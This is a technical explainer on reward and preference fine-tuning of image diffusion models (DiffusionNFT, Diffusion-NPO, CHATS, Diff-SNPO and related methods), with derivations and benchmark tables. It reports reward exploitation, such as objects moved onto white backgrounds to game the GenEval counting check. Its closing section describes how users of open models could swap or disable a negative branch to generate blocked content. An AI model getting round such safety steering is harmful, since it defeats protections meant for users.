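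$$L = r\,\lVert v^+ - v\rVert^2 + (1-r)\,\lVert v^- - v\rVert^2$$

Both terms are ordinary squared errors, and training minimizes both. When a sample fails, training fits the mirrored prediction to the bad picture, which pushes the actual prediction in the opposite direction.

To see where the minimum lies, let $d = v_\theta - v_{\text{old}}$ be the change in the prediction and $h = v - v_{\text{old}}$ the old model's error. The loss for one image becomes

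$$L = \beta^2\lVert d\rVert^2 - 2\beta\,(2r-1)\,d\cdot h + \lVert h\rVert^2$$

The middle term rewards moving towards an image with $r$ above 0.5 and away from one with $r$ below 0.5. The first term pulls the new prediction back to the old prediction. An image with $r = 0.5$ contributes only this pull.

Many pictures could lie behind the same noisy image, so the best prediction depends on an average over them:

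$$d^* = \frac1\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(2r-1)\,h\big]$$

If the old model is accurate, its errors average to zero and this simplifies to $2\delta/\beta$, where

$$\delta = p\,(\bar v_{\text{good}} - v_{\text{old}}) = (1-p)\,(v_{\text{old}} - \bar v_{\text{bad}})$$

Here $p$ is the average $r$ at that noisy image, and $\bar v_{\text{good}}$ and $\bar v_{\text{bad}}$ are the average velocities of successes and failures. The old prediction lies on the line between these two averages, so the direction towards the successes is also the direction away from the failures.

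The size of the step depends on $\beta$. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026), which adapts the method to models that predict an average velocity, notes that the optimum exactly matches the distribution of successes when $\beta = 2p$ (the paper writes $\alpha$ for $p$). When successes and failures are equally common, $\beta = 1$ therefore has the same optimum as rejection fine-tuning. Zheng and colleagues also used $\beta = 0.1$, which makes the step ten times as long, and the theory does not guarantee that a step of that size still improves the images.

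### A one-number case

Suppose the velocity is a single number, the old prediction is 0 and $\beta = 1$. The true velocity is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure. The success contributes $(v_\theta - 1)^2$ to the loss. For the failure, the mirrored prediction is $-v_\theta$, so its term is $(-v_\theta + 1)^2$, which is also smallest at $v_\theta = 1$. The failure therefore also pushes the prediction towards the success, and the loss can't fall below zero.

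A related method, advantage weighted matching, lacks this lower bound. *Flow-Factory* (2026) describes its loss as the ordinary velocity error multiplied by the image's advantage, which measures how far the image's score is above or below average. With advantages of +1 and −1, the loss in this example is $(v_\theta-1)^2 - (v_\theta+1)^2 = -4v_\theta$.

| New prediction | DiffusionNFT, success | DiffusionNFT, failure | DiffusionNFT, total | Advantage-weighted loss |
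|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −8 |
| 10 | 81 | 81 | 162 | −40 |

Both losses have a slope of −4 at the old prediction, so the first small step is the same. After that, DiffusionNFT's pull towards the old model grows and stops the prediction at 1, whereas the advantage-weighted loss keeps falling, so something else must limit how far the prediction moves. DiffusionNFT's minimum stays at 1 only until the developer updates the old model for the next round.

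### Results on Stable Diffusion 3.5

Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a 2.5-billion-parameter model, with a rank-32 LoRA. Each round used 24 images for each of 48 prompts, or 1,152 images in total, so 1,000 rounds require more than a million images. They trained and tested the model without classifier-free guidance, which made its starting scores very low.

The main comparison for DiffusionNFT was with FlowGRPO, an earlier online method. FlowGRPO adds randomness to each denoising step, then makes the steps that led to high-scoring images more likely and those that led to low-scoring images less likely. On GenEval, DiffusionNFT went from 0.24 to 0.98 within about 1,000 rounds, while FlowGRPO reached 0.95 after more than 5,000 rounds with guidance. Across four tasks, DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times faster in elapsed time.

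The advantage is mostly speed. When FlowGRPO also started without guidance, it reached 0.97 on GenEval after 4,000 rounds. FlowGRPO learns from low-scoring samples too, so the comparison tests different ways of using them and doesn't show whether using them helps.

In a longer experiment, they trained one model on five rewards in stages. The table shows the results, with HPSv2.1 multiplied by 100. They did not use the last three measures in training.

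| Measure | Original, no guidance | Original, with guidance | DiffusionNFT, no guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| Accuracy of text in images | 0.12 | 0.59 | 0.91 |
| PickScore | 20.51 | 22.34 | 23.80 |
| CLIP score | 0.237 | 0.285 | 0.293 |
| HPSv2.1 | 20.4 | 27.9 | 33.1 |
| Aesthetic score | 5.13 | 5.36 | 6.01 |
| ImageReward | −0.58 | 0.85 | 1.49 |
| UnifiedReward | 2.02 | 3.03 | 3.49 |

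The gains on the last three measures are encouraging, but those measures also predict human taste, so they are not fully independent of PickScore and HPSv2.1. Training on one reward had clearer drawbacks. The model that reached 0.98 on GenEval had a PickScore of 21.92 and a text accuracy of 0.36, both lower than the original model's scores with guidance.

### Why training collapses without the failures

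When Zheng and colleagues removed the negative term, the rewards collapsed almost immediately. They concluded that negative signals are essential in online training of diffusion models, and noted that this differs from language models, for which rejection fine-tuning works well.

Later work suggests another reading. *DiffusionART* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with the old model fully updated after every round, and found that training on the negative term alone also collapsed. This is puzzling if both terms point in the same improving direction, because either should then be enough.

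Their explanation is that the old model's errors do not average to zero. The sampler generates a picture by following the model's predictions. Training then adds fresh noise to the finished picture and computes the true velocity, and the average of these velocities differs from the model's prediction. In the one-number case, suppose this gap is 0.4, so the success has a velocity of 1.4 and the failure −0.6. The success term alone is then smallest at 1.4 and the failure term alone at 0.6, but together they are still smallest at 1.

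The gap is unrelated to which picture is better, but training on one term alone adds it to the model in every round. On this account, the failures matter because they balance the successes, and the collapse does not show that the failures contain information the successes lack.

The balance is also imperfect, because twice the improving direction comes with a leftover term of $(2p-1)$ times the gap, which vanishes only where $p$ is one half. At pure noise, none of the picture is visible and $p$ is one half. As the noise clears, the noisy image starts to show whether the picture is good or bad, so $p$ can move away from one half and the leftover term can grow.

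This may explain why DiffusionNFT needs a second safeguard. After each round, Zheng and colleagues moved the old model only part of the way towards the new one:

$$\theta_{\text{old}} \leftarrow \eta\,\theta_{\text{old}} + (1-\eta)\,\theta$$

With $\eta = 0$, training was fast at first and then collapsed, while $\eta = 0.9$ made it slow. The usual schedule raised $\eta$ gradually to 0.5, but training on text accuracy alone required increasing that maximum to 0.999.

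A lagging old model generates slightly outdated images, and the loss pulls the new model back towards it. Wan, Chen and colleagues tested these two effects separately. When they kept the outdated images but removed the pull, training still collapsed. When they removed the lag but made two updates per round, so that the second included a pull back to the starting point, training did not collapse during the run, though it was 15.2 times slower. These tests suggest that stability comes from the pull rather than the outdated images.

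DiffusionNFT's settings do not transfer easily between models. With the GenEval settings for Stable Diffusion 3.5, it was unstable on FLUX.1-dev and scored 0.849 after 500 steps. DiffusionART, the alternative from Wan, Chen and colleagues, scored 0.968. They had not retuned DiffusionNFT for the larger model, so the difference mainly shows how sensitive DiffusionNFT is to its settings.

DiffusionART still uses low-scoring images. For each prompt, it multiplies each image's difference from the average image by the difference between its score and the average score. The mean of these products is a direction towards the high-scoring images and away from the low-scoring ones. Training shifts the model's predictions for that prompt in this direction without adding fresh noise to the finished images, so the gap isn't part of the training target. Two updates per round provide the pull back. On Stable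 Diffusion 3.5 Medium, DiffusionART learned about as fast as DiffusionNFT with tuned settings.

### Image editing

Online training suits image editing because the developer needs only original pictures and instructions, not finished edits. *UniWorld-V2* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied DiffusionNFT to three editing models with 27,572 such examples. A general vision-language model scored each edit from 0 to 5. The paper used the average of the possible scores, weighted by the model's probability for each, instead of the score the model wrote. These averages agreed with human choices between pairs of edits 74.7 per cent of the time, compared with 60.8 per cent for written scores.

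The largest gains were on FLUX.1 Kontext Dev, an open editing model, whose score rose from 3.71 to 4.02 on ImgEdit and from 6.00 to 6.74 on GEdit-Bench. Qwen-Image-Edit, a stronger model, rose from 4.35 to 4.48 and from 7.54 to 7.76 on the same benchmarks. DiffusionNFT also beat FlowGRPO on ImgEdit. Training the three models took 24, 48 and 72 A100 processors, with another eight for scoring.

Relative scores can also be misleading in image editing when nearly every attempt succeeds, as may happen if the instruction is to turn a car red. Dividing by a tiny standard deviation then magnifies trivial differences, so some successful edits are treated as failures. *UniWorld-V2* therefore drops groups with a high average score and little spread. This raised Qwen-Image-Edit's GEdit-Bench score only from 7.74 to 7.76.

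A general scorer may also miss errors in movement, such as a person who should turn round but only changes expression. For *MotionEdit*, Wan, Ke and colleagues (2025) took 10,157 pairs of frames from generated videos, each showing a scene before and after a movement. Half of their reward came from the *UniWorld-V2* scorer. The other half came from comparing the movement of each part of the edited picture with the movement between the paired frames, and included a penalty for edits that barely moved anything. Without that penalty, the model could have avoided errors by leaving the picture almost unchanged.

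FLUX.1 Kontext Dev's overall quality score for motion edits, on a 0–5 scale, rose from 3.84 to 4.20 with the general scorer alone and to 4.25 with the combined reward. Its motion alignment, out of 100, rose from 53.73 to 54.58 and 55.45 respectively. The general scorer alone therefore produced most of the gain in overall quality, while the specialised signal helped more with the movement itself. Neither editing project tested training without failures. The *FireRed-Image-Edit-1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes another editing model that uses DiffusionNFT, with a reward for the accuracy and layout of edited text.

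### Reward exploitation and lost variety

Newly generated negative samples correct only the faults that the scorer can detect. *UniWorld-V2* found that with a 3-billion-parameter scorer, edits drifted away from the source image while the reward rose. A 7-billion-parameter scorer reduced the problem.

Models also exploit rewards based on fixed rules, such as GenEval, which checks the number, colour and position of objects. *ReNFT* (Bao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that when the prompt specified a number of objects, DiffusionNFT learned to put them on plain white backgrounds, where they are easier to count. *GARDO* (2025) found that training on GenEval lowered the aesthetic score, PickScore and HPSv3. A KL penalty for drift reduced this damage, but the model then reached only 0.72 on GenEval in 400 steps. *GARDO* applies the penalty selectively and reports a better balance between the GenEval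 score and the other scores. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) found that an adaptive KL penalty reduced the white backgrounds while keeping the reward high.

DiffusionNFT also makes images for the same prompt more alike. Bao and colleagues generated 12 images for each of 100 prompts and measured the average perceptual distance between images for the same prompt. Training on PickScore reduced this distance from 0.242 to 0.119, and training on GenEval reduced it from 0.339 to 0.149. The original model used guidance, which also reduces variety, so these figures may understate the effect of training. FlowGRPO's results were similar, at 0.122 and 0.176, which suggests the problem comes more from repeatedly optimising a score than from DiffusionNFT's loss function.

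Bao and colleagues tried to reverse the damage with different negatives. They generated two images for each prompt from the same noise. For one, they used the original model at every third step. For the other, they used the trained model without the prompt at every third step, which brings out tendencies it has learned to show whatever the prompt. The higher-scoring image usually became the positive example and the lower-scoring one the negative. In the PickScore experiment, they overrode some of these choices so that at least half the positives were images made partly with the original model.

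After 50 steps of this training, the perceptual distance was 0.189 for the PickScore model and 0.231 for the GenEval model. PickScore was 23.26, compared with 23.51 for continued DiffusionNFT training, and GenEval was 0.937, compared with 0.946. Much of the variety therefore returned with little loss of reward, though both models remained less varied than the original.

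## Training a model of bad images and steering away from it

At every sampling step, classifier-free guidance subtracts a negative prediction, which usually comes from the same network with an empty prompt. In 2025, Wang and colleagues proposed Diffusion-NPO (negative preference optimization), which instead fine-tunes a second network to draw bad pictures and subtracts its predictions. If that network tends to draw six-fingered hands, the sampler steers away from them without the user having to type a negative prompt.

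Wang and colleagues note that hobbyists had already made files such as "badhand", which encode unwanted features in an artificial word for the negative prompt. A fine-tuned network can represent many more kinds of fault than one such word.

Diffusion-NPO trains a model to denoise bad images better, then steers away from that model during sampling. This training is the opposite of gradient ascent, which makes a model worse at denoising such images.

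### Why guidance adds little to ordinary preference training

Most preference methods produce a single set of weights, and the sampler uses it for both the prompted and the negative prediction. Wang and colleagues argue that this weakens guidance because ordinary training moves both predictions towards what people like, although the negative prediction should move away from it.

Suppose that training shifts the prompted prediction by a small amount $d$ in the direction people prefer. The guided prediction weights the prompted and negative predictions by $\omega+1$ and $-\omega$. If the negative prediction also shifts by $d$, the guided prediction moves by $(\omega+1)d - \omega d = d$. The contrast between the branches doesn't shrink in this case, but guidance no longer amplifies what the model has learned. If the negative prediction stays where it was, the guided prediction moves by $(\omega+1)d$,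 and if the negative prediction shifts by $-d$, the guided prediction moves by $(2\omega+1)d$. At $\omega = 6.5$, which is 7.5 in the other convention, the guided prediction moves by $d$, $7.5d$ and $14d$ in the three cases.

Later measurements by Tee and colleagues support the premise. After ordinary Diffusion-DPO training of Stable Diffusion 1.5, the negative branch's implicit reward was higher for the dispreferred image than for the preferred one in only 31.86 per cent of pairs. The branch that the sampler steers away from therefore gave the better image the higher reward in more than two thirds of pairs.

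### The weight-mixing experiment

Wang and colleagues first tested the idea without training anything new. They generated images as usual, with Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned by Diffusion-DPO in both branches. They then generated the images again from the same random seeds, using a blend of 60 per cent Diffusion-DPO weights and 40 per cent original weights in the negative branch. The blend clearly improved results on the four measures they used: PickScore, HPSv2, ImageReward and the aesthetic score.

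If $\theta$ stands for the original weights and $\eta$ for the change that Diffusion-DPO made to them, the blend is

$$\theta + 0.6\,\eta = (\theta + \eta) - 0.4\,\eta$$

The negative model is further back along the direction of preference training than the positive model. In the calculation above, its prediction shifts by $0.6d$ instead of $d$, so the guided prediction moves by $3.6d$ at $\omega = 6.5$.

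Using the original model alone as the negative branch would raise this to $7.5d$, but it worked less well, because the two branches have to differ, but not by too much. This setup resembles autoguidance, an earlier technique that guides a model with a weaker version of itself. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the setup raised PickScore from 21.12 to 21.26 but lowered HPSv2 from 27.19 to 26.96. On SDXL, the pictures became blurry and PickScore fell to 21.44, compared with 22.57 for Diffusion-DPO under ordinary guidance.

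The blend might only exaggerate what Diffusion-DPO has learned, in which case longer training would do the same. To test this, Wang and colleagues trained Diffusion-DPO for up to ten times the usual 2,000 steps. Its PickScore peaked at 21.19, whereas the standard model with a trained negative branch reached 21.47 with 4,000 steps' worth of training. On ImageReward, however, Diffusion-DPO alone overtook that combination after 6,000 steps. Adding the negative branch still improved the average on every measure at each length of training.

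### Training on reversed preferences

A trained negative model can learn faults that lie in other directions, while the blend can only move backwards along the path that preference training took. Training the negative model requires no new data or loss function. For a pairwise method, the developer swaps the winner and loser in every pair, so the six-fingered violinist becomes the winner. For a method with reward scores between 0 and 1, the developer replaces each score $R$ with $1-R$.

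With the pairs swapped, the Diffusion-DPO loss pulls the prediction towards a definite target, the true noise in the six-fingered picture, so the model learns what such a picture looks like. The loss also pushes the prediction away from the true noise in the five-fingered picture, and this push has no natural stopping point.

Wang and colleagues also tried making the training data worse. Mildly corrupting the bad images, for example with blur, barely raised PickScore, from 21.58 to 21.60, while extreme corruption made the outputs deviate badly. Shuffling the prompts so they no longer matched the images lowered PickScore only to 21.55, so the negative model apparently depends little on which faults are paired with which prompts.

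### Why separately trained branches clash

The obvious way to sample is to put the positively trained model in one branch and the negatively trained model in the other. Wang and colleagues found that their predictions often differ too much for this to work. They illustrate the problem with two independent noise predictions, each with a variance of 1. Multiplying a random quantity by a constant multiplies its variance by the square of that constant, so the combination has a variance of

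$$(\omega+1)^2 + \omega^2 = 2\omega^2 + 2\omega + 1$$

At $\omega = 6.5$ this is 98.5, so the typical size of the combined noise is nearly ten times what the sampler expects.

Two models that start from the same weights and see the same noisy image are nowhere near independent. If their predictions have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance becomes

$$1 + 2\omega(\omega+1)(1-\rho)$$

When the predictions are identical, $\rho = 1$ and the variance stays at 1. But guidance magnifies even small differences between them. At $\omega = 6.5$, a correlation of 0.99 gives a variance of about 2, and a correlation of 0.9 gives 10.75.

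The repair is to build part of the positive model into the negative one. With $\delta$ as the change from training on reversed preferences, the negative branch uses the weights

$$\theta_{\text{neg}} = \theta + \alpha\,\eta + \beta\,\delta$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ lie between 0 and 1. (This $\beta$ is a mixing factor, not the penalty in the DPO loss.) At $\alpha = 1$, the negative branch contains everything the positive model learned, and the two differ only by $\beta\delta$. Lowering $\alpha$ moves them further apart.

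Results on DreamShaper, a community version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, show the trade-off. With $\alpha = 1$, the negative branch raised the aesthetic score from 6.09 to 6.17 and ImageReward, which also takes the prompt into account, from 0.713 to 0.740. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the aesthetic score rose to 6.50, but ImageReward fell to 0.663, below its starting value.

### Results for images and video

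The table gives average scores on Pick-a-Pic prompts. The Diffusion-DPO figures for Stable Diffusion 1.5 come from a second evaluation in the paper's appendix. The main results list a much weaker Diffusion-DPO baseline, with an HPSv2 of 25.05 instead of 27.19, which makes the gain from the negative branch look about six times as large.

| Model | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
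|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | 20.75 | 26.84 | 0.106 | 5.54 |
| SD 1.5, negative branch | 21.26 | 27.36 | 0.203 | 5.67 |
| SD 1.5, Diffusion-DPO | 21.12 | 27.19 | 0.27 | 5.65 |
| SD 1.5, Diffusion-DPO and negative branch | 21.58 | 27.60 | 0.31 | 5.76 |
| SDXL | 22.06 | 27.89 | 0.625 | 6.11 |
| SDXL, negative branch | 22.32 | 28.11 | 0.683 | 6.14 |
| SDXL, Diffusion-DPO | 22.57 | 28.58 | 0.877 | 6.10 |
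| SDXL, Diffusion-DPO and negative branch | 22.69 | 28.78 | 0.921 | 6.11 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, changing only the negative branch raised PickScore by 0.51, compared with 0.37 for Diffusion-DPO, and combining the two raised it by nearly the sum of both gains. On SDXL, changing only the negative branch raised PickScore about half as much as Diffusion-DPO did, and adding the change to Diffusion-DPO raised it by only another 0.12.

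Wang and colleagues also asked 15 volunteers to each compare 50 pairs of images, with one image in each pair made with the negative branch and the other without it. The volunteers saw the clearest improvement in fine detail. They also tended to prefer the colour and lighting of the images made with the branch, and to a lesser extent their composition.

For video, Wang and colleagues built on VADER, which fine-tunes the VideoCrafter2 model directly on reward scores. They trained two negative models on prompts about animals and tested them on new animal prompts and on prompts about people. The model trained against PickScore raised PickScore from 22.97 to 24.16 on animals and from 22.55 to 23.35 on people, but it lowered the aesthetic score on both. The model trained against HPSv2 and the aesthetic score improved all four measures on both sets, most clearly the two it was trained against. These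 results show that the method works on video and on new subjects, but each negative model mostly steers away from what its own reward model scores poorly.

### Self-NPO: bad images without labels

*Self-NPO* (2025) examines whether the negative model needs human preferences. People tend to dislike pictures with blurred details or broken structure, so a weakened copy of the original model could replace a model trained on their dislikes. The copy must still resemble the original, or the variance problem returns.

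Training the model on its own output satisfies both conditions. The samples stay close to what the model already produces, but they contain its typical errors, which training reinforces. Disturbing the sampler while it generates the training images helps further.

Generating complete images for this purpose would be slow, so the method uses a shortcut called truncated diffusion fine-tuning:

1. It takes a real image, adds noise, and lets the original model remove part of that noise over a few steps.
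2. At that point it asks the original model for its best estimate of the finished picture.
3. It adds more noise to the partly denoised image and trains the copy to predict that estimate.

The last step has to start from the partly denoised image, because adding noise directly to the estimate would give the copy the wrong kind of input. The estimate is an average over many possible pictures, so it is too smooth.

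On Stable Diffusion 1.5, *Self-NPO* raised PickScore from 20.75 to 21.00, about half the gain from human preferences, but it scored higher than Diffusion-NPO on ImageReward (0.282 vs. 0.203). On SDXL, its PickScore was 22.26, compared with 22.25 for a negative model trained on human choices. The paper concedes that a method without labels may not be able to perform as well as one with labels.

These results and those from the shuffled prompts suggest that much of the benefit comes from using a slightly worse version of the same model in the negative branch, whatever made it worse. This is convenient for improving general quality, but it would not help a developer who wants to avoid particular content, such as gore, because a model's own flawed samples contain no information about which well-drawn pictures are unwelcome.

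### CHATS: training the two models together

Diffusion-NPO trains its two models separately and reconciles them afterwards. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CHATS*, train them together and also change how the sampler combines them. In the notation used for Diffusion-DPO, the loss is

$$L_{\text{CHATS}} = -\log\sigma\big(-T\,[\Delta_w^{+} + \Delta_l^{-}]\big)$$

Here $\Delta_w^{+}$ is the change in the positive model's error on the preferred image, and $\Delta_l^{-}$ is the change in the negative model's error on the dispreferred image. The two changes are added, so training lowers both errors. If they were subtracted, as in ordinary DPO, the negative model would learn to avoid the images it is supposed to represent, and it would collapse. The two models affect each other only through the weight on the pair, which shrinks once their combined improvement is large enough.

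The sampler then uses three predictions:

$$\hat\epsilon = (1+s)\,\epsilon^{+}(\text{prompt}) + \alpha s\,\epsilon^{-}(\text{prompt}) - (1+\alpha)s\,\epsilon^{-}(\text{empty})$$

At the default settings of $s = 5$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the weights are 6, 2.5 and −7.5. CHATS therefore adds the negative model's prediction for the prompt and subtracts only its prediction without a prompt, so it steers away from bad images less than its two-model design suggests. If the prompt is for a violinist, the negative model's prediction still contains useful information about violins and bows. A negative $\alpha$ would subtract the prompted prediction too, but HPSv2 rose as $\alpha$ went from 0 to about 0.5 and then levelled off.

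To save time, Fu and colleagues merge the negative model's two predictions into one. They mix the numerical representations of the prompt and the empty prompt in the same proportions and run the negative model once on the mixture. This approximation worked well in their tests.

The main comparison in the CHATS paper favours CHATS partly because the methods were trained on different data. CHATS used Open Image Preferences, which has 7,459 pairs of high-quality images, while Diffusion-DPO used Pick-a-Pic, which is about a hundred times as large. The table compares the two methods on SDXL with the same training data, using HPSv2 scores on prompts for photographs and paintings. Plain SDXL scored 26.88 on photographs and 28.19 on paintings.

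| Training data | Diffusion-DPO, photographs | CHATS, photographs | Diffusion-DPO, paintings | CHATS, paintings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | 28.34 | 28.67 | 29.83 | 30.12 |
| Open Image Preferences | 28.16 | 29.62 | 29.03 | 31.08 |

CHATS leads by about 0.3 points on Pick-a-Pic and by 1.5 to 2 points on the smaller set. Fu and colleagues explain that both images in each pair of the smaller set come from strong models and are close in quality. Diffusion-DPO learns only from the slight difference between them, whereas CHATS can learn from each image separately.

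Another of their experiments suggests that most of the gain came from training on good pictures. They took a model built for e-commerce, which scored 26.09 on HPSv2, and fine-tuned it with the ordinary loss on every image in the small set, good and bad alike. This raised the score to 28.64. Using only the preferred images gave 28.70, training two models gave 29.15, and the full sampling rule gave 29.30. About four fifths of the total improvement therefore came from fine-tuning on attractive images, without any information about which ones people had rejected.

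### Diff-SNPO: both preferences in one network

Tee and colleagues (2026) object to the resources that two networks require and to Diffusion-NPO's merging step. Before merging, the negative model's implicit reward was higher for the dispreferred image in 63.80 per cent of pairs. After merging, this fell to 52.34 per cent, barely above chance. The loss on these reversed preferences rose from 0.648 to 0.703, slightly worse than the 0.693 of a model that has learned nothing.

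Tee and colleagues conclude that merging dilutes what the negative model has learned, though they acknowledge that its accuracy at recognizing bad images is not a definitive measure of performance. Merging also raised HPSv2, so a model that was worse at recognizing bad images made a better negative branch. The negative model's closeness to the positive model seems to matter at least as much as what it has learned about people's dislikes.

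Their alternative, Diff-SNPO (the S is for "simple"), uses the two modes one network already has, with and without a prompt. It trains on the normal pair when the prompt is present and on the swapped pair when the prompt is blank. The prompted mode learns to favour the five-fingered violinist, and the blank mode learns to favour the six-fingered one. The modes share nearly everything else, which should keep their predictions similar without any merging.

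A naive version with the Diffusion-DPO loss made the pictures steadily blurrier. When the same pair appears once with its prompt and once without, the first update pulls the model towards the good image and away from the bad one, and the second does the reverse. Where the model uses the same weights in the same way with and without a prompt, the updates cancel, leaving the Diffusion-DPO loss's tendency to make both images harder to denoise. Tee and colleagues attribute the blur to the falling likelihood of preferred images combined with the conflicting gradients, which the network resolves by averaging.

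Bounded DPO breaks the symmetry by giving each push a weight of 0.9 instead of 1 at the start of training. In the same example, the shared weights now receive a net pull of 0.1 towards each image instead of none, which may be enough to offset the downward drift. With Bounded DPO, the likelihood of preferred images rose steadily and the blur disappeared. Results hardly changed across the other mixing values Tee and colleagues tested, but were much worse when the push had its full weight.

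The next table shows their comparison on Pick-a-Pic prompts, averaged over four random seeds.

| Method | SD 1.5, PickScore | SD 1.5, ImageReward | SDXL, PickScore | SDXL, aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 20.64 | 0.122 | 22.13 | 5.885 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 21.01 | 0.297 | 22.59 | 5.888 |
| Diffusion-NPO | 21.46 | 0.379 | 22.67 | 5.945 |
| CHATS | 21.05 | 0.300 | 22.34 | 5.879 |
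| Diff-SNPO | 22.24 | 0.694 | 22.69 | 5.813 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Diff-SNPO raised PickScore by 1.60 points, enough to overtake plain SDXL on that measure, although Diff-SNPO and PickScore were both trained on choices from Pick-a-Pic. Bounded DPO without reversed preferences raised it by only 0.51, so the bound alone can't explain the gain. The blank mode recognized dispreferred images with 57.45 per cent accuracy, better than the merged Diffusion-NPO model.

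On SDXL, the lead over Diffusion-NPO is within the margin of error, and the aesthetic score fell slightly below that of the original model. Tee and colleagues attribute this drop to the preferred images in Pick-a-Pic, as they do the similar drop with Bounded DPO. Diffusion-NPO avoided the drop, so someone using SDXL would have to choose between slightly better-looking images and a method that needs less compute.

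Each training step takes 12.25 seconds for Diff-SNPO and twice that for Diffusion-NPO, which trains two models. Total training time on SDXL was 498 processor-hours for Diff-SNPO and 3,184 for Diffusion-NPO, but most of the reduction beyond the twofold difference per step comes from a shorter training schedule. A developer who already has a Diffusion-DPO model needs to train only the negative model for Diffusion-NPO, in which case Diff-SNPO is no faster per step.

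Sampling is also faster, at 0.48 images per second on Stable Diffusion 1.5, compared with 0.27 for Diffusion-NPO and 0.11 for CHATS. A single network can process the prompted and blank inputs together, while two networks have to run in turn. The CHATS figure is hard to reconcile with Fu and colleagues' finding that CHATS slowed SDXL by only 11 per cent for single images and 3 per cent for batches of four. The two teams used different models and processors, and may have implemented the sampling rule differently.

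### Contrastive guidance with separate modules

Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, return to separate networks but leave the original model in place. They fine-tune one copy on preferred images and another on dispreferred images, both with the ordinary denoising loss. The sampler adds the difference between the two copies to the original model's prediction:

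$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{ref}} + w\,\big(\epsilon_{\text{good}} - \epsilon_{\text{bad}}\big)$$

Subtracting one copy's prediction from the other's serves the same purpose as Park and colleagues' matched pairs. Both copies can generate violins, bows and concert halls, so those parts of their predictions should largely cancel, and the difference in the hands should remain. An unpaired folder of six-fingered violinists and another of good ones would therefore be enough, although any other consistent difference between the folders, such as the lighting, would also affect the guidance.

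The method has no merging step, but the variance problem could still arise because $w$ multiplies any disagreement between the copies. Brief training probably limits the problem. Jiang and colleagues trained each copy for only 500 steps, at about a twentieth of the learning rate that Wallace and colleagues used for Diffusion-DPO, so the copies stay close to the original and to each other, and $w$ enlarges only a small difference. In tests of guidance strength on SDXL, scores rose until $w$ reached about 6 and then fell, though they fell less for modules trained for fewer steps. Very strong guidance made the pictures look unnatural and eventually chaotic.

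They also tested a simpler version without a model of bad images. It uses a Diffusion-DPO model as $\epsilon_{\text{good}}$ and the original model as $\epsilon_{\text{bad}}$, so the sampler exaggerates whatever Diffusion-DPO changed.

Jiang and colleagues compared methods by counting how often each one beat plain SDXL for the same prompt, then averaging the results over six measures and two sets of prompts.

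| Method on SDXL | Average win rate against plain SDXL |
|---|---|
| Diffusion-NPO's negative branch alone | 54.1% |
| Diffusion-DPO | 65.2% |
| Diffusion-DPO with Diffusion-NPO's negative branch | 70.0% |
| Simpler version, no model of bad images | 70.3% |
| Separate good and bad modules | 70.8% |

The lead over Diffusion-NPO combined with Diffusion-DPO is less than one point. The lead over Diffusion-NPO alone is larger, at 70.8 to 54.1 per cent, but that version has no positively trained model. On SDXL, the model of bad images adds almost nothing to the simpler version. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the separate modules did better, averaging 68.8 per cent compared with 63.7 for the simpler version. The two versions also differ in their training loss, so the comparison does not isolate the contribution of the bad-image module.

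The modules can also guide models other than the one they came from. Adding them to an SDXL model already trained with Diffusion-DPO raised its average win rate from 65.2 to 71.2 per cent. Jiang and colleagues report that, at suitable guidance strengths, both of their methods gave higher rewards, a lower FID and more varied images than Diffusion-DPO. Sampling takes about twice as long.

### Who controls the negative branch

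All these methods keep a model of bad images and rely on the sampler to steer away from it. They can still draw the unwanted images, and the negative model is better at drawing them than it was before training. Diffusion-NPO usually stores the negative model's training as a small LoRA file, and anyone who loads that file into the prompted branch can generate bad images.

Someone who runs an open model on their own machine can set the guidance strength to zero, put the original model back in the negative branch, or swap the two branches and steer towards the forbidden content. This matters a great deal when the steering is meant to prevent nudity or gore, but hardly at all when it is meant to improve hands, since few users would gain much by switching it off. With Diff-SNPO, typing any text into the negative-prompt box may remove much of the protection, because the text replaces the blank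 prompt used in the reversed training.

A company that offers its model only through a website is in a better position, because it controls the sampler and can keep the negative branch running. But guidance shifts each prediction without ruling anything out, so a prompt that pushes strongly toward the unwanted content may overcome it. The company also has to keep using a two-branch sampler, which excludes many of the fast models that generate an image in a few steps without guidance.

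Distillation, which trains one network to reproduce the output of a system that needs more compute, could move the steering into the weights, leaving users no negative branch to remove. Jiang and colleagues distilled their three-part sampler into a single model, which scored highest more often than the alternatives on every measure they tested. But they tested image quality, and distillation only teaches the new model to imitate the steered output on the prompts it sees in training. If it starts from the original weights, it may still be able to draw the unwanted pictures for other prompts.

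## Where dispreferred images come from

Most of the preference methods described so far used the same rejected images. *Linear-DPO* (2026), a variant of Diffusion-DPO, calls the second version of Pick-a-Pic "the standard dataset" for this work, and *ToPO* (2026) still used it to train Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. Training on this dataset pushes a model away from whatever the rejected images have in common, so it matters why people rejected them.

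### How users built Pick-a-Pic

Kirstain and colleagues built a web application and advertised it on Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit. A user typed any prompt, saw two generated images, and either picked one or declared a tie. The application then replaced the rejected image with a new one, and the user compared the pair again, repeating this until they changed the prompt. The users were volunteers who wanted pictures and, unlike ImageReward's annotators, they received no criteria for choosing.

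In a pilot study, showing two images with a tie option gave better agreement between raters and kept users more engaged than showing two or four images without ties. Users had to log in with a Gmail or Discord account, and the team limited each user to a set number of judgements, initially 1,000. The team also banned people who generated explicit content, opened several copies of the application at once or judged implausibly fast, though some explicit images remained in the data.

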